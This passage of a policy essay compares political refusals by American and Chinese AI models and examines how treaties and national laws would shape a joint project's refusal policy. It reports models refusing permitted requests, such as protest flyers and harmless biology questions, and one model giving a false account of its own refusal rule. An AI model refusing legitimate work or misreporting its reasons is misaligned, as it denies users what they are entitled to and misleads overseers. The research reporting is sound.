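Liu and colleagues also tested requests that most people would call harmful. They matched 58 political requests, on subjects such as rigging an election or staging a coup, with 58 nonpolitical ones of similar severity, such as breaking into computers. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and all of the nonpolitical ones. The American models refused 64.7% and 94.3%, respectively.

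The gap between the two groups was therefore 24.1 points for political requests and 5.7 points for nonpolitical ones. Subtracting gives

24.1 − 5.7 = 18.4 points,

which measures how much more the countries differ on politics than on other harms. (It only happens to equal the gap in the Chinese-language test.)

With only eight models, a difference of this size could easily be luck. The researchers checked by splitting the models into two labeled groups of four in all 70 possible ways. About a quarter of the splits produced a difference at least as large (p = 0.243), and researchers usually want fewer than one in twenty. Two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also account for the whole difference, which is −0.9 points without them. Claude Opus 4.7 and the Chinese model Qwen3.8 Max refused the same share of the political requests, 87.9%.

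This result is consistent with the experiment with place names, because Chinese and American developers may broadly agree that a model shouldn't help someone stage a coup and still disagree about whether it should help with a petition in Chengdu.

Where a model was built predicts even less about its refusals in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared refusals of biological research requests and found no detectable difference between American and Asian models (p = 0.393). Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, while several American models and every Asian model from a developer other than Kimi's, including DeepSeek, refused fewer than 7%.

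Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, concluded that the country a request concerns has no effect on refusals. They tested seven models on 3,600 prompts. Half came from tweets that the platform had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold. For the other half, a model adapted questions that are sensitive in China to the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel as well.

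Their results show large differences between models from the same country. Two small American models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B, refused 63% and 21% of the prompts, while GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 refused 37% and 39%. The conclusion about countries is less convincing, because in the researchers' own comparison the models refused most often about China and Russia and least often about the United States and France. The researchers found that a model that refused often about one country also refused often about the others, but such a model could still refuse most often about China.

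The adapted prompts also matched each other less closely than Liu and colleagues' prompts did. Rewriting a question about Tibetan independence for Italy changes more than the place names, so the models may have been responding to a milder question.

### American models and requests about China

The least expected result in Liu and colleagues' experiment was that the American models refused none of the 288 requests set in foreign democracies but 22.9% of the same requests when they were set in China. Nearly all of the refused requests were for help organizing people. The published percentages imply that the models refused roughly 45% of the requests for help organizing a lawful activity in China.

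No Chinese law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to refuse such a request from someone in Ohio, so the developer's government can't be the whole explanation for refusals. American models also reacted more to which side the user took. Organizing raised their refusals by about 22 points when the user opposed the government and by 7 when the user supported it.

The pattern extends beyond China, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six developers, including Meta, by asking for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively punish some criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan,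 Britain and the United States).

The researchers sent their requests in English from Australia, where people can legally criticize all of these governments. On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Refusal rates varied widely between models, as the figures for eight of the ten show.

| Model | Developer's country | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
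|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 16% | 59% |

The two Chinese models are hard to tell apart from Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They might have refused more on DeepSeek's own service, since the researchers ran them on a cloud platform with the optional safety filters turned off. But Google made both a model that never refused and one that refused almost a third of the requests about restrictive places, so developers clearly have a good deal of freedom over what their models refuse.

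Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested against President Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused a flyer against Turkey's president, it wrote that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". The flyers against Trump show that it had no such rule, or at least didn't follow it. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

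Gemini 3 Pro refused one request for a flyer on the grounds that it could not violate Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. Australia is a founder in MacAskill's plan, and its delegates could reasonably ask why a model their country partly owned was applying Thai law to a user in Brisbane.

However, speech laws don't explain all of the results. Taiwan allows people to criticize its leaders, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. The model may have learned that Taiwan is a sensitive subject without learning anything about Taiwanese law.

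The kind of request also matters. The models refused 41% of requests for yes-or-no opinions about the same leaders and institutions in both groups of places. They refused more than 90% of requests to justify violence or satirize leaders violently, again with almost no difference between the groups.

The researchers studied only a few places, which they chose deliberately. They estimate that the odds of a model refusing to write a flyer or poem are about nine times as high for restrictive places, with a plausible range from about three to 27 times. Restrictive places also differ from the others in ways besides their speech laws. For example, the web probably contains many more English-language jokes about Donald Trump than about the king of Cambodia, so a model has trained on more examples of the first.

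### Answers that favor one side

A model can also answer every question and still favor one government. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, had two American and two Chinese models write on 60 political issues, half concerning the United States and half concerning China. The tasks were ordinary, such as writing a letter to the user's boss or an outline for a report. Each model received 36,000 prompts, in English and Chinese.

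Refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 5.3%, depending on the model, the language and the country discussed. The two Chinese models had the highest rates, 5.3% and 3.7%, when they wrote in Chinese about China. Their refusals follow the pattern in the other studies, but someone using the models for everyday writing would rarely notice it.

Stance varied much more. Another AI model graded each text from wholly favorable to wholly critical. For issues concerning China, the share of wholly favorable texts from DeepSeek-V3 rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese. The share from the American model Llama-3.3 also rose, from 7.0% to 16.7%. Across all 60 issues, switching the language changed the stance slightly more than switching between American and Chinese models did.

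Pan and Xu found the opposite for refusals, which depended more on the model's origin than on the language. The two results are compatible. Models from both countries learn from much of the same Chinese text, which could shape what they write about China. Each developer's later training and filters could determine whether the model answers.

The Oversight Board's opinion questions show that two models can differ widely without refusing. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's clear answers about Chinese leaders and institutions favored them, compared with one of Claude Sonnet 4's 31. A refusal policy wouldn't affect this difference, so member states that cared about it would need a separate rule on how the model describes governments.

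### Law, training data or caution?

Chinese law could explain much of what Chinese models refuse, because the state checks whether companies follow its content rules. Pan and Xu cite the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, which names companies that had improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive material. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study released before the rules took effect in August 2023, also refused much less than the later ones. But it came from an academic project, which may be why it refused less, and one early model is not enough for a before-and-after comparison.

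Training data is a second possible cause, and it could affect models in any country. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, closely matched material the state had scripted or curated. This was about 41 times the match rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

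The researchers then further trained an American model, Llama 2 13B, on 6,400 documents of this kind. When they asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more favorable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. According to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), training on state-scripted news had a stronger effect than training on other Chinese text, so the Chinese language alone wasn't responsible. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that after training on 64,000 documents, the model described China as a democracy, while the original called it an autocracy.

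Outsiders can't retrain commercial models this way, so Waight and colleagues compared their answers in two languages. Human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also gave more favorable answers in the local language where the press was less free. The team ran these tests in 2023 and 2024, but the influence has probably not faded. Messing, a team member, later found that newer models complete distinctive phrases from state media more often than the older ones did.

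State media can make up a much larger share of the text in languages with few websites. In Uyghur, it accounts for as much as 17.8% of web data, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*.

The retraining experiment is good evidence about cause, because the researchers changed the training text. But it measured how favorable the answers were, and a model that praises a government may still criticize it. State media may lead to refusals too, for instance if the training text often describes protests in China as illegal, but the experiment didn't test this. Osmonbekov also notes that neither this study nor the Oversight Board's shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

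A third possibility is that the models are cautious in general. People can be arrested for protesting in Beijing, so a model that had learned to protect users might refuse to help organize a protest there, whatever its developer thought of the Chinese government. When models in the Oversight Board's test said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. General caution fits the American results well, but these percentages are based on the models' own explanations, which the Oversight Board considers unreliable.

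A general tendency to refuse requests written in Chinese is easier to rule out. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 22 models on requests unrelated to Chinese politics and found that they refused in Chinese about as often as they did on average across eight languages.

These causes are hard to separate partly because they influence one another. Russia punishes people who write favorably about gay rights, so Russian websites contain mostly the official view, and the law affects a model trained on those websites even if no official contacts its developer. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives this as a reason for filtering Russian text when training a model for European languages. The filtering also drew on decisions by Latvia's media regulator to block sites linked to the Russian state in response to propaganda, so both governments influenced the training data.

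It is also unclear at which stage a refusal enters a model. Ko cites research suggesting that DeepSeek-R1's censorship comes at least partly from training, not only from filters on the company's servers, since it appears in several languages and passes to other models trained on R1's answers. Yadav and colleagues compared one such model, a Llama that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's output, with an ordinary Llama of the same size. When asked mild questions about whether they could discuss certain topics, the ordinary Llama refused outright 0.9% of the time and the retrained one 11.8%. But the ordinary Llama gave more partial refusals, 19.9% against 6.5%, so retraining seems to have changed the form of the refusals more than their total number.

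None of the studies isolates the cause of the refusals. American and Chinese developers differ in their laws, training text, customers and engineering, so comparing their models can't show which difference matters. Changing the city in a request shows that the place matters but not how the model came to treat it differently. The requests in Liu and colleagues' experiment also differed in more than the city's name, because organizing a petition is more dangerous in Chengdu than in Toulouse.

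A joint project could run a better experiment because it would own a powerful model and control its training. Its staff could make several copies of one partly trained model, train each copy on labels from a different member state, and send all of them the same petition request with the cities changed. They could repeat the experiment with state media removed from the original training text.

The answer would affect what the members could achieve by negotiating. If the refusals come mainly from labels, the members could change the refusals by agreeing on new labels. If they come mainly from text on the web, a model could refuse to criticize the king of Thailand even though no member had proposed such a rule.

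## Which refusals would members agree on, and which would divide them?

Members of a joint project would have to agree on what online content to forbid, much as governments recently did when negotiating the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The convention, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in December 2024, requires its parties to criminalize certain acts, including spreading some kinds of images and text. Negotiators agreed to criminalize content involving sexual abuse and exploitation, but they did not agree on terrorist or extremist content.

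The convention received 72 signatures at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Tennant. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that by early December 2026 it had 96 signatures but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. The United States has not signed. The text is therefore good evidence of what diplomats could accept, but weaker evidence of what their parliaments will accept.

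### What the cybercrime convention bans

Most of the crimes in the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) are technical, such as breaking into a computer, but three articles deal with sexual content and contact. Article 14 covers making, sharing, seeking or possessing child sexual abuse material showing anyone under 18. Article 15 covers using a computer to arrange a sexual offense against a child, and Article 16 covers spreading an adult's intimate images without consent.

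The details were hard to settle even here. Every delegation wanted to protect children, according to *The final call*, a brief from a research group on organized crime (Walker and Oliveira, 2024). But delegates disagreed about whether to punish teenagers for pictures they take of themselves, and about whether the material had to show a real child. They left both points to each state, which may exempt the teenagers and may limit the crime to material showing "an existing person".

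Iran forced votes on some of these details on the second-to-last day. It wanted to delete the words "without right" from Article 14, which allow exceptions for people with a lawful reason to handle such images, such as police officers. The committee refused by 98 votes to 44. A proposal to remove the option about real children lost by 94 to 51. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024), all nine founders in MacAskill's plan voted against both deletions, as did India, while China voted for both.

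The option about real children matters for AI because an image generator can draw a child who doesn't exist. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appear to show children, although obscene ones remain illegal. Other founders punish such images more broadly. Still, none of the nine governments seems likely to vote for a model that draws them. A project can refuse things that some members don't punish, as long as no member wants the model to produce them.

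Qatar, one of the three states that have ratified the treaty, declared that it isn't bound by any of the three articles because they contradict Islamic law and Qatari social values. Its reservation appears in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. Qatar presumably objects to the exceptions, such as the one for consensual images, rather than to the ban on abuse.

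### How the terrorism and extremism articles fell

A United Nations draft of November 2022 contained four articles on political crimes, covering extremism, terrorism, calls for the violent overthrow of another state's government, and the denial or justification of genocide and of the crimes judged at Nuremberg. The extremism article would have banned material urging people to break the law out of hatred, including political, ideological, racial or religious hatred. Illegal acts needn't be violent, so a leaflet for an unauthorized march could qualify if a court found that it was motivated by hatred. The terrorism article covered "advocacy and justification of terrorism", without defining terrorism, and the spreading of "strife, sedition, hatred or racism".

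According to *So Close, So Far* (Bannelier and Lostri, 2024), the whole draft listed nearly 30 crimes and its May 2023 successor only about a dozen. That September, some governments tried to restore the missing articles. UNODC's *Working document of the informal open-ended meeting on Group 4* (2023) lists Russia, Nicaragua, Egypt, Eritrea, North Korea and Nigeria as supporters of the extremism article and one version of the terrorism article. Turkey and Belarus supported another version of the terrorism article. Only Russia and Nicaragua supported the article on genocide denial.

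Eight of MacAskill's nine founders asked to delete all of these articles. The document doesn't list the ninth, Japan, on either side, though Japan opposed a separate article on incitement to racial and religious hatred, which China supported. Neither China nor India signed on to the articles on terrorism and extremism. China had earlier proposed a different crime, the "dissemination of false information" (The Record, *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes 'dissemination of false information'*), which was also dropped.

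Russia argued that the General Assembly had asked for a "comprehensive" treaty, and submitted dictionary definitions of the word in support. It also argued that existing laws couldn't stop terrorists from using the internet. Its opponents replied that states cooperate well only on crimes they define clearly and agree on, and that catch-all provisions would make the treaty's scope unclear. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, had also warned against broad offenses of extremism and terrorism because governments often use vague cybercrime laws to punish lawful speech.

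Bannelier and Lostri recount that in February 2024 Russia offered to replace several of its articles with one that listed terrorism, extremism, "rehabilitation of Nazism", drug trafficking and other crimes, and required each state to punish them under its own law. This removed most of the wording that delegates had objected to, but brought them no closer to agreeing on what the words meant. The proposal also failed.

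At the last session, the Russian Federation (2024) cited the March 2024 attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow and said its planners had used the internet. Almost every government would agree that shooting concertgoers is terrorism. The dispute was about the other cases the article would have covered, and a clear and horrifying case gave the other delegations no reason to accept Russia's view of those.

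The finished convention does cover some terrorist crimes indirectly. Article 4 requires states to punish online versions of the offenses in other UN treaties they have joined, such as those on terrorist bombings and financing. States can also use the convention to share electronic evidence about any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Russia's maximum sentence for spreading false information about its army is longer than that, so Russia could ask another party for a blogger's emails. Walker and Oliveira point out, however, that a state may refuse if it believes the request is meant to punish political opinions.

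The argument is about to resume, because the General Assembly has asked the same committee to draft a supplementary protocol on additional crimes. The committee next meets in January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) describe the proposals so far in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* Russia again wants to include terrorism and extremism, and China wants to include terrorism and the intentional use of AI to spread false information. The EU wants any new crimes to be narrow and clearly defined, while Britain and New Zealand want proof that existing treaties leave a gap. The United States doubts that talks should start before the main convention has taken effect, and Brazil has warned against adding offenses without enough international agreement, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. According to an analysis in Lawfare,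 Russia is unlikely to find enough support.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Agreement is much wider on biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has nearly 190 parties and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193. All nine founders belong to both, as do China, India and Russia. The chemical treaty requires each party to make the forbidden acts crimes for its own citizens, and it forbids helping anyone else to commit them. In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously ordered every state, including those outside the treaties, to stop private groups from acquiring such weapons.

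These treaties apply regardless of who uses a weapon or for what cause. A guerrilla army that used sarin against an occupying force would break the same rule as an occupier that used it against the guerrillas. The chemical treaty covers any toxic chemical unless it is held for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fits that purpose, so chlorine is legal for treating water but not for filling shells. The treaty also lists substances, including nerve agents such as sarin, that states may keep only in small amounts for purposes such as medical research and protection.

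States disagree about what the chemical weapons treaty allows and how to enforce the biological weapons treaty, but neither dispute gives a government a reason to want a chatbot to help strangers make nerve gas. The chemical treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and in 2002 Russian forces pumped a powerful anesthetic into a Moscow theater to end a siege, killing more than 120 hostages. In 2021 the treaty's members voted, over Russia's objections, that police may not release such drugs as an aerosol. The biological treaty has no inspectors because the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001.

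Members can agree that an AI should refuse to help design a weapon even when they disagree about whether states should be allowed to have it. New Zealand has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, while the United States, Britain, China and India keep nuclear arsenals. All five would want a public model to refuse a stranger's request for a nuclear weapon design.

### Ten requests and eleven members

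National laws give a rough idea of where members of a joint project would disagree. As an illustration, the table below sorts MacAskill's nine founders, along with China and India, by how their laws treat ten texts or images that a user might request.

A member "bans" the content if publishing it, or giving it to someone who plans to use it, is a crime there or something a court can order the person to stop. A member "protects" it if the content is lawful and a constitution or rights law lets people defend it in court. "Unregulated" means that the law does neither clearly. If b members ban something and p members protect it, the number of conflicting pairs is

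b × p.

| Request | Bans it | Protects it | Unregulated | Conflicts, nine founders | Conflicts, all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for sarin, for an attack | All eleven | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| Sexual image of a real child | All eleven | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| Plan to bomb a commuter train | All eleven | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| Summary of disputed war deaths, with each claim attributed | None | Founders except Australia; India | Australia, China | 0 | 0 |
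| Essay denying the Holocaust | Germany, Netherlands, Canada, Australia | United States, Japan, South Korea | Britain, New Zealand, China, India | 12 | 12 |
| Essay praising North Korea's government | South Korea | Other founders except Australia; India | Australia, China | 7 | 8 |
| Placard supporting Palestine Action | Britain | Other founders except Australia; India | Australia, China | 7 | 8 |
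| Leaflet for the China Democracy Party | China | Founders except Australia; India | Australia | 0 | 9 |
| Map showing Taiwan as a separate country | China | Founders except Australia; India | Australia | 0 | 9 |
| Map putting Muzaffarabad, in Pakistani-held Kashmir, in Pakistan | India | Founders except Australia | Australia, China | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | | | 26 | 54 |

Germany's criminal code punishes Holocaust denial directly. In 2022 Canada criminalized denial that willfully promotes antisemitism, except in private conversation. Dutch courts have treated denial as a criminal insult to Jews as a group. In 2002 an Australian court used the Racial Discrimination Act to order a man to remove it from his website. Britain has no specific offense, but the European Court of Human Rights generally refuses to protect denial. New Zealand and India have broader laws against stirring up hostility between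 groups, which might or might not apply to a particular essay.

The other bans come from South Korea's National Security Act, Britain's Terrorism Act, India's map law, and China's map rules and subversion law. Chinese courts gave long sentences to activists who tried to register the China Democracy Party in 1998. Laws that protect expression include the American First Amendment, the Canadian charter of rights, Britain's Human Rights Act, New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act, and the constitutions of Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and India. Australia has no general right to free speech, only a freedom of political communication that its High Court has inferred, so the table lists its lawful texts as unregulated. China's constitution mentions free speech, but people can't rely on it in court.

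Three of the ten requests produce a conflict among the nine founders. Adding China and India raises that to six, and the number of conflicts between pairs of members, counting each request separately, rises from 26 to 54. Part of that increase comes from having more pairs, but founders also conflict with the newcomers more often than with each other. Pairs of founders conflict in 26 of 360 cases (7%), while pairs of a founder and a newcomer conflict in 26 of 180 (14%). The other two conflicts are between China and India.

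These totals depend heavily on the choice of requests. Including more requests about maps would make the newcomers look more troublesome, and including more about hate speech would do the same to the founders. Some entries are also debatable. South Korea punishes praise for the North only when the writer knows that it endangers the state or the democratic order. The entry on Palestine Action rests on the assumption that no other member has banned the group, and Britain's Supreme Court could still lift the British ban. The overall pattern is more reliable than the totals, with no conflict over the deadliest requests and conflict even between close allies over political speech.

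Conflicting laws also don't necessarily mean that members would disagree about refusals. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, but the EU, speaking for all its members, asked to delete the cybercrime convention's article on denying Nazi crimes. A government may want a ban for its own people but oppose putting Russia's wording, or any shared wording, in a treaty. Conversely, a law that stops the state from jailing someone for writing an essay doesn't oblige anyone else to write it. Private developers in the United States can refuse to produce Holocaust denial. A government-owned project is harder to classify, because a lawyer could describe its refusal either as the project choosing its own words or as official censorship.

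### How the votes would fall

Since a major decision in MacAskill's plan needs two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders, the United States can block one alone, and so can any four founders, however small their shares. If all the equity carries votes, the nine founders together have

52% + 15% = 67%,

which is only a third of a percentage point above two-thirds.

If each member votes according to its own law, members that ban a text will vote for a rule that makes the model refuse it, members that protect the text will vote for one that makes the model write it, and members without a clear law will accept either rule.

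Neither rule on Holocaust denial passes. The refusal rule fails because the United States opposes it. The United States, Japan and South Korea support the rule to write the essay, and Britain and New Zealand go along, but that makes only five of the six founders required. Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia are exactly enough to block it, and they can also block the model's release, since deployment is another major decision.

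On the essay praising North Korea, eight founders would accept a rule to write it. Forethought's note doesn't divide the 15% among the eight smaller founders, but if they hold equal shares, each has 1.875%. Without South Korea, the founders have

67% − 1.875% = 65.125%,

which is about 1.5 points too little. South Korea could therefore block the rule alone unless members outside the founding group voted for it. Britain could do the same with the placard.

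China and India would lose the vote on all three requests that become disputed when they join. Everyone outside the founding group holds at most 33% combined, which is too little to block the nine founders when they vote together. India could make the earlier disputes easier to settle. If it bought 2% of the equity and voted for the rule allowing the essay on North Korea, the rule would pass despite South Korea's objection.

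Adding China and India therefore doubles the number of disputed requests in the table without adding any deadlocks. But Beijing would have little reason to join a project whose other members could outvote it on Taiwan every time, and it might demand a different voting rule first.

The calculation changes if companies buy equity, because their shares don't carry votes. If companies bought the whole 23% set aside for new investors, only 77% of the equity would vote, and the American share of the votes would be

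52 / 77 = 67.5%.

The United States would then have two-thirds of the vote share by itself. It would still need five others under the version of the rule that also counts founders, but the draft treaty requires only that two-thirds, so under the treaty it could decide every question in the table alone.

### Would like-minded founders really split?

The founders' record at the UN supports the view that they wouldn't. All nine voted the same way on Iran's two proposals about Article 14, and again when Iran tried to remove a paragraph that bars states from using the convention to suppress human rights. On that last vote, India sided with Iran, while China abstained. The EU, Britain, New Zealand and the United States are also urging restraint on the new protocol.

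The founders mostly agreed to leave subjects out of the treaty. Allies can easily agree to this because each keeps its own law. Germany can still prosecute Holocaust deniers while the United States protects them. But a joint model asked to write an essay denying the Holocaust can't follow both laws.

The founders also split over the convention's treatment of personal data, which they regulate differently. The EU and its members refused to cooperate without strong protection for personal data, while the United States said that no universal right to such protection existed, according to Bannelier and Lostri. They again agreed without resolving the difference, settling on a text that lets each state transfer data under its own law and its international obligations.

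They have drifted further apart since the convention's adoption. Australia and Britain signed in Hanoi, and Germany, Canada and the Netherlands followed between June and September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Japan, South Korea and New Zealand hadn't signed by late September. Signing closes on December 31, 2026, according to the UN Treaty Collection. The United States, once a leading voice in the talks, was absent when the committee met in January 2026, and Tennant reports significant opposition to the treaty within the country. In July, the United States also opposed a text that its allies supported, in the vote on the UN's counter-terrorism strategy.

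Under MacAskill's rule, four small founders, or the United States alone, can hold up a decision on a single essay. Even rare splits can therefore cause delays, even though the objection rightly says that the founders would split less often than a larger group.

### Are contested requests too few to matter?

Most people who use a chatbot will never ask for a map of Kashmir or a placard for a banned group. If a joint model received a billion requests a day and one in 100,000 was contested, there would be 10,000 contested requests a day, which is a lot to argue about but a tiny share of the model's work. On this view, the members should agree on what to refuse about weapons and child abuse, where a wrong answer does the most damage, without waiting to settle the rest.

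The cybercrime convention partly supports this. Its negotiators agreed on a text only after dropping the articles on terrorism and extremism, but the convention is still useful against fraud and hacking. The weapons treaties support it more strongly. If a joint project is mainly meant to prevent a catastrophe, its members already agree on most of the refusals that serve this purpose.

But the number of requests is a poor guide to how much governments care about them. Delegates kept returning to the dropped articles for more than a year, and Russia is now trying to bring them back in a protocol. An Indian member of parliament demanded a ban on the DeepSeek chatbot over a single exchange about Arunachal Pradesh. A government also has to answer for the placard in a way it doesn't for the billion ordinary requests, because its courts may be trying people for carrying the same words.

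How often the problem arises also depends on who can use the model. If only project scientists could use it, it would get few requests for placards, and the project's members could leave most contested words undefined. But MacAskill's plan promises cooperating countries outside the project cheap, restricted access to its models. Companies in those countries could build public chatbots on them, and people there would bring local disputes that the project's members had never voted on.

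## Can a refusal policy work without agreed definitions?

Governments have extradited bombers and frozen bank accounts for decades without agreeing on what terrorism is. They relied on several legal devices, any of which a joint AI project could borrow. But a device is not much use unless it settles how the model should respond to requests that members disagree about.

One such request concerns the fighters from the occupied province, who ambush foreign soldiers and some of whom once bombed a bus full of civilians. A user asks for a leaflet that urges young people to join them, praises the ambushes and gives a phone number. It should not mention the bus or include instructions for violence. Suppose the project has eleven members, MacAskill's nine founders plus China and India. Seven list the group as terrorist and four don't, and one of those four lets the group keep an office in its capital.

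### Treaties on single acts

Diplomats who couldn't agree on a general definition of terrorism wrote treaties against particular acts. The first, in 1963, covered crimes on aircraft, and the UN now counts 19 such treaties and protocols.

The 1997 treaty on bombings makes it an offense to set off an explosive or other lethal device in a place such as a street, government building or railway, with intent to kill, seriously injure or cause extensive destruction. The offense has no political element, so a court can convict a bomber without deciding whether he is a terrorist. About 170 states have joined, and each must prosecute or extradite any suspect it finds on its territory.

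The dispute over occupation still came back. The treaty excludes armed forces in an armed conflict, and the coordinator later reused that wording for the draft comprehensive convention. When Pakistan joined in 2002, it declared that the treaty didn't apply to armed struggle against foreign occupation. Governments including Germany, India and the United States objected.

The 1999 treaty on financing terrorism had to specify which acts it banned people from funding. It covers offences under nine earlier treaties and any other act intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or anyone else taking no active part in an armed conflict, in order to frighten a population or coerce a government. The added wording is close to a general definition of terrorism, and nearly every state has joined the treaty. It covers the bus bombing but probably not the ambush, because soldiers on patrol in a war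 are taking an active part in it. Egypt, Jordan and Syria declared that armed resistance to occupation wasn't terrorism under this definition.

Russia proposed a treaty on nuclear terrorism in 1998. No government wanted private groups to have radioactive weapons, but the talks lasted until 2005, partly because some states wanted the treaty to cover governments' nuclear weapons too. The diplomats eventually added a clause stating that the treaty does not address whether states may lawfully use nuclear weapons.

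A refusal policy of this kind would list types of help, such as making a bomb, choosing a target or handling radioactive material. The members could agree on it fairly quickly, and it would cover the most dangerous requests, but not the leaflet. The bombings treaty does apply to people who knowingly contribute to a group's bombings, but nothing in the request suggests that the group is planning another bombing.

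A 2005 Council of Europe treaty extended the method to recruitment. It criminalizes recruiting someone into a group so that they will contribute to a terrorist offense, meaning any offense in the single-act treaties. If the fighters don't count as armed forces, an ambush with a bomb on a public road may fall under the bombings treaty, while an ambush with rifles probably falls under none of them. Oddly, a model would therefore need information about the group's weapons to apply this rule to the leaflet.

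Drafters could avoid the word "terrorist" by having the model refuse recruitment material for any armed group. Labelers could apply that rule consistently. But if the rule exempts national armies, the model will write recruiting posters for the occupying army and refuse to write them for the fighters, which is the kind of arrangement that supporters of the OIC's text complain about. If it covers armies, none of the eleven defense ministries can use the model for recruiting. They might accept that, since an army can hire an advertising agency, but the model would also refuse to write a recruiting poster for a country defending itself against invasion.

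### Lists of named groups

Officials can use a list to act against a group without first agreeing on why it is terrorist. The UN's best-known list grew out of sanctions that the Security Council imposed on the Taliban in 1999. It now covers al-Qaida, the Islamic State, and people and groups linked to them. UN members must freeze the assets of everyone on it. A committee of the Council's fifteen members adds names by consensus, so any member can block a name.

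China used that power for years to block the listing of Masood Azhar, the founder of the Pakistani group Jaish-e-Mohammed. The committee had listed the group in 2001 but listed Azhar only in May 2019, after the group had claimed the bombing that killed 40 Indian paramilitary police. The Council also removes names when politics changes. In November 2025 it removed Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, who had once led al-Qaida's Syrian branch.

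In 2004 the Council set up a working group to consider sanctions on terrorists unconnected with al-Qaida or the Taliban, but its members never agreed on a wider list. The fighters' group would therefore appear only on national lists, which often conflict. The Netherlands has treated all of Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and militia, as terrorist since 2004. The EU, which includes the Netherlands, listed only Hezbollah's military wing in 2013. A labeler following Dutch policy would have refused a leaflet for a Hezbollah youth club, while one following the EU's list might have written it.

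The Model Spec contains an example much like the leaflet, in which a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join the Islamic State. OpenAI wants the model to refuse, and to offer to explain how such pamphlets work and how communities can counter them. In another example, the model tells someone thinking of joining that the United States, the UN and the EU have designated the group. This is a good answer about the Islamic State, but it doesn't help a labeler with a group that seven governments list and four don't.

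The members could settle such cases by having the model refuse to promote any group that at least *k* of the eleven members had listed. If *k* is 1, the model refuses the leaflet, but it also refuses the placard for Palestine Action in every country because Britain has banned that group. If *k* is 11, it writes the leaflet. If *k* is 6, a simple majority, it refuses the leaflet and writes the placard. Agreement might be easier if the members chose *k* before they knew which groups it would affect. After that, each national listing would also count as a vote on the model's behavior, and governments would lobby one another to add or remove names.

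Someone also has to decide what counts as promoting a listed group. In 2021 the Oversight Board reviewed an Instagram post that encouraged people to discuss the prison conditions of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which Meta treats as a terrorist group. Moderators had removed the post, although guidance that Meta had mislaid for three years allowed such discussion.

### Resolutions 1373 and 1566

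On September 28, 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. It orders every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. It also requires states to suppress "recruitment of members of terrorist groups", so it bears directly on the leaflet. The Council didn't define terrorism and left each state to apply its own law.

This made fast action possible. The treaty on financing had only a handful of parties before the September 11 attacks, but enough states joined for it to take effect the following April. A new committee reviewed states' reports on what they had done. Its first chairman, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, said the committee would decide by consensus, where necessary, whether an act was terrorism.

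Governments could also use the resolution to pass whatever laws they liked. In December 2001 China amended its criminal code to punish terrorist financing and lengthen sentences for leaders of terrorist organizations, without defining terrorism.

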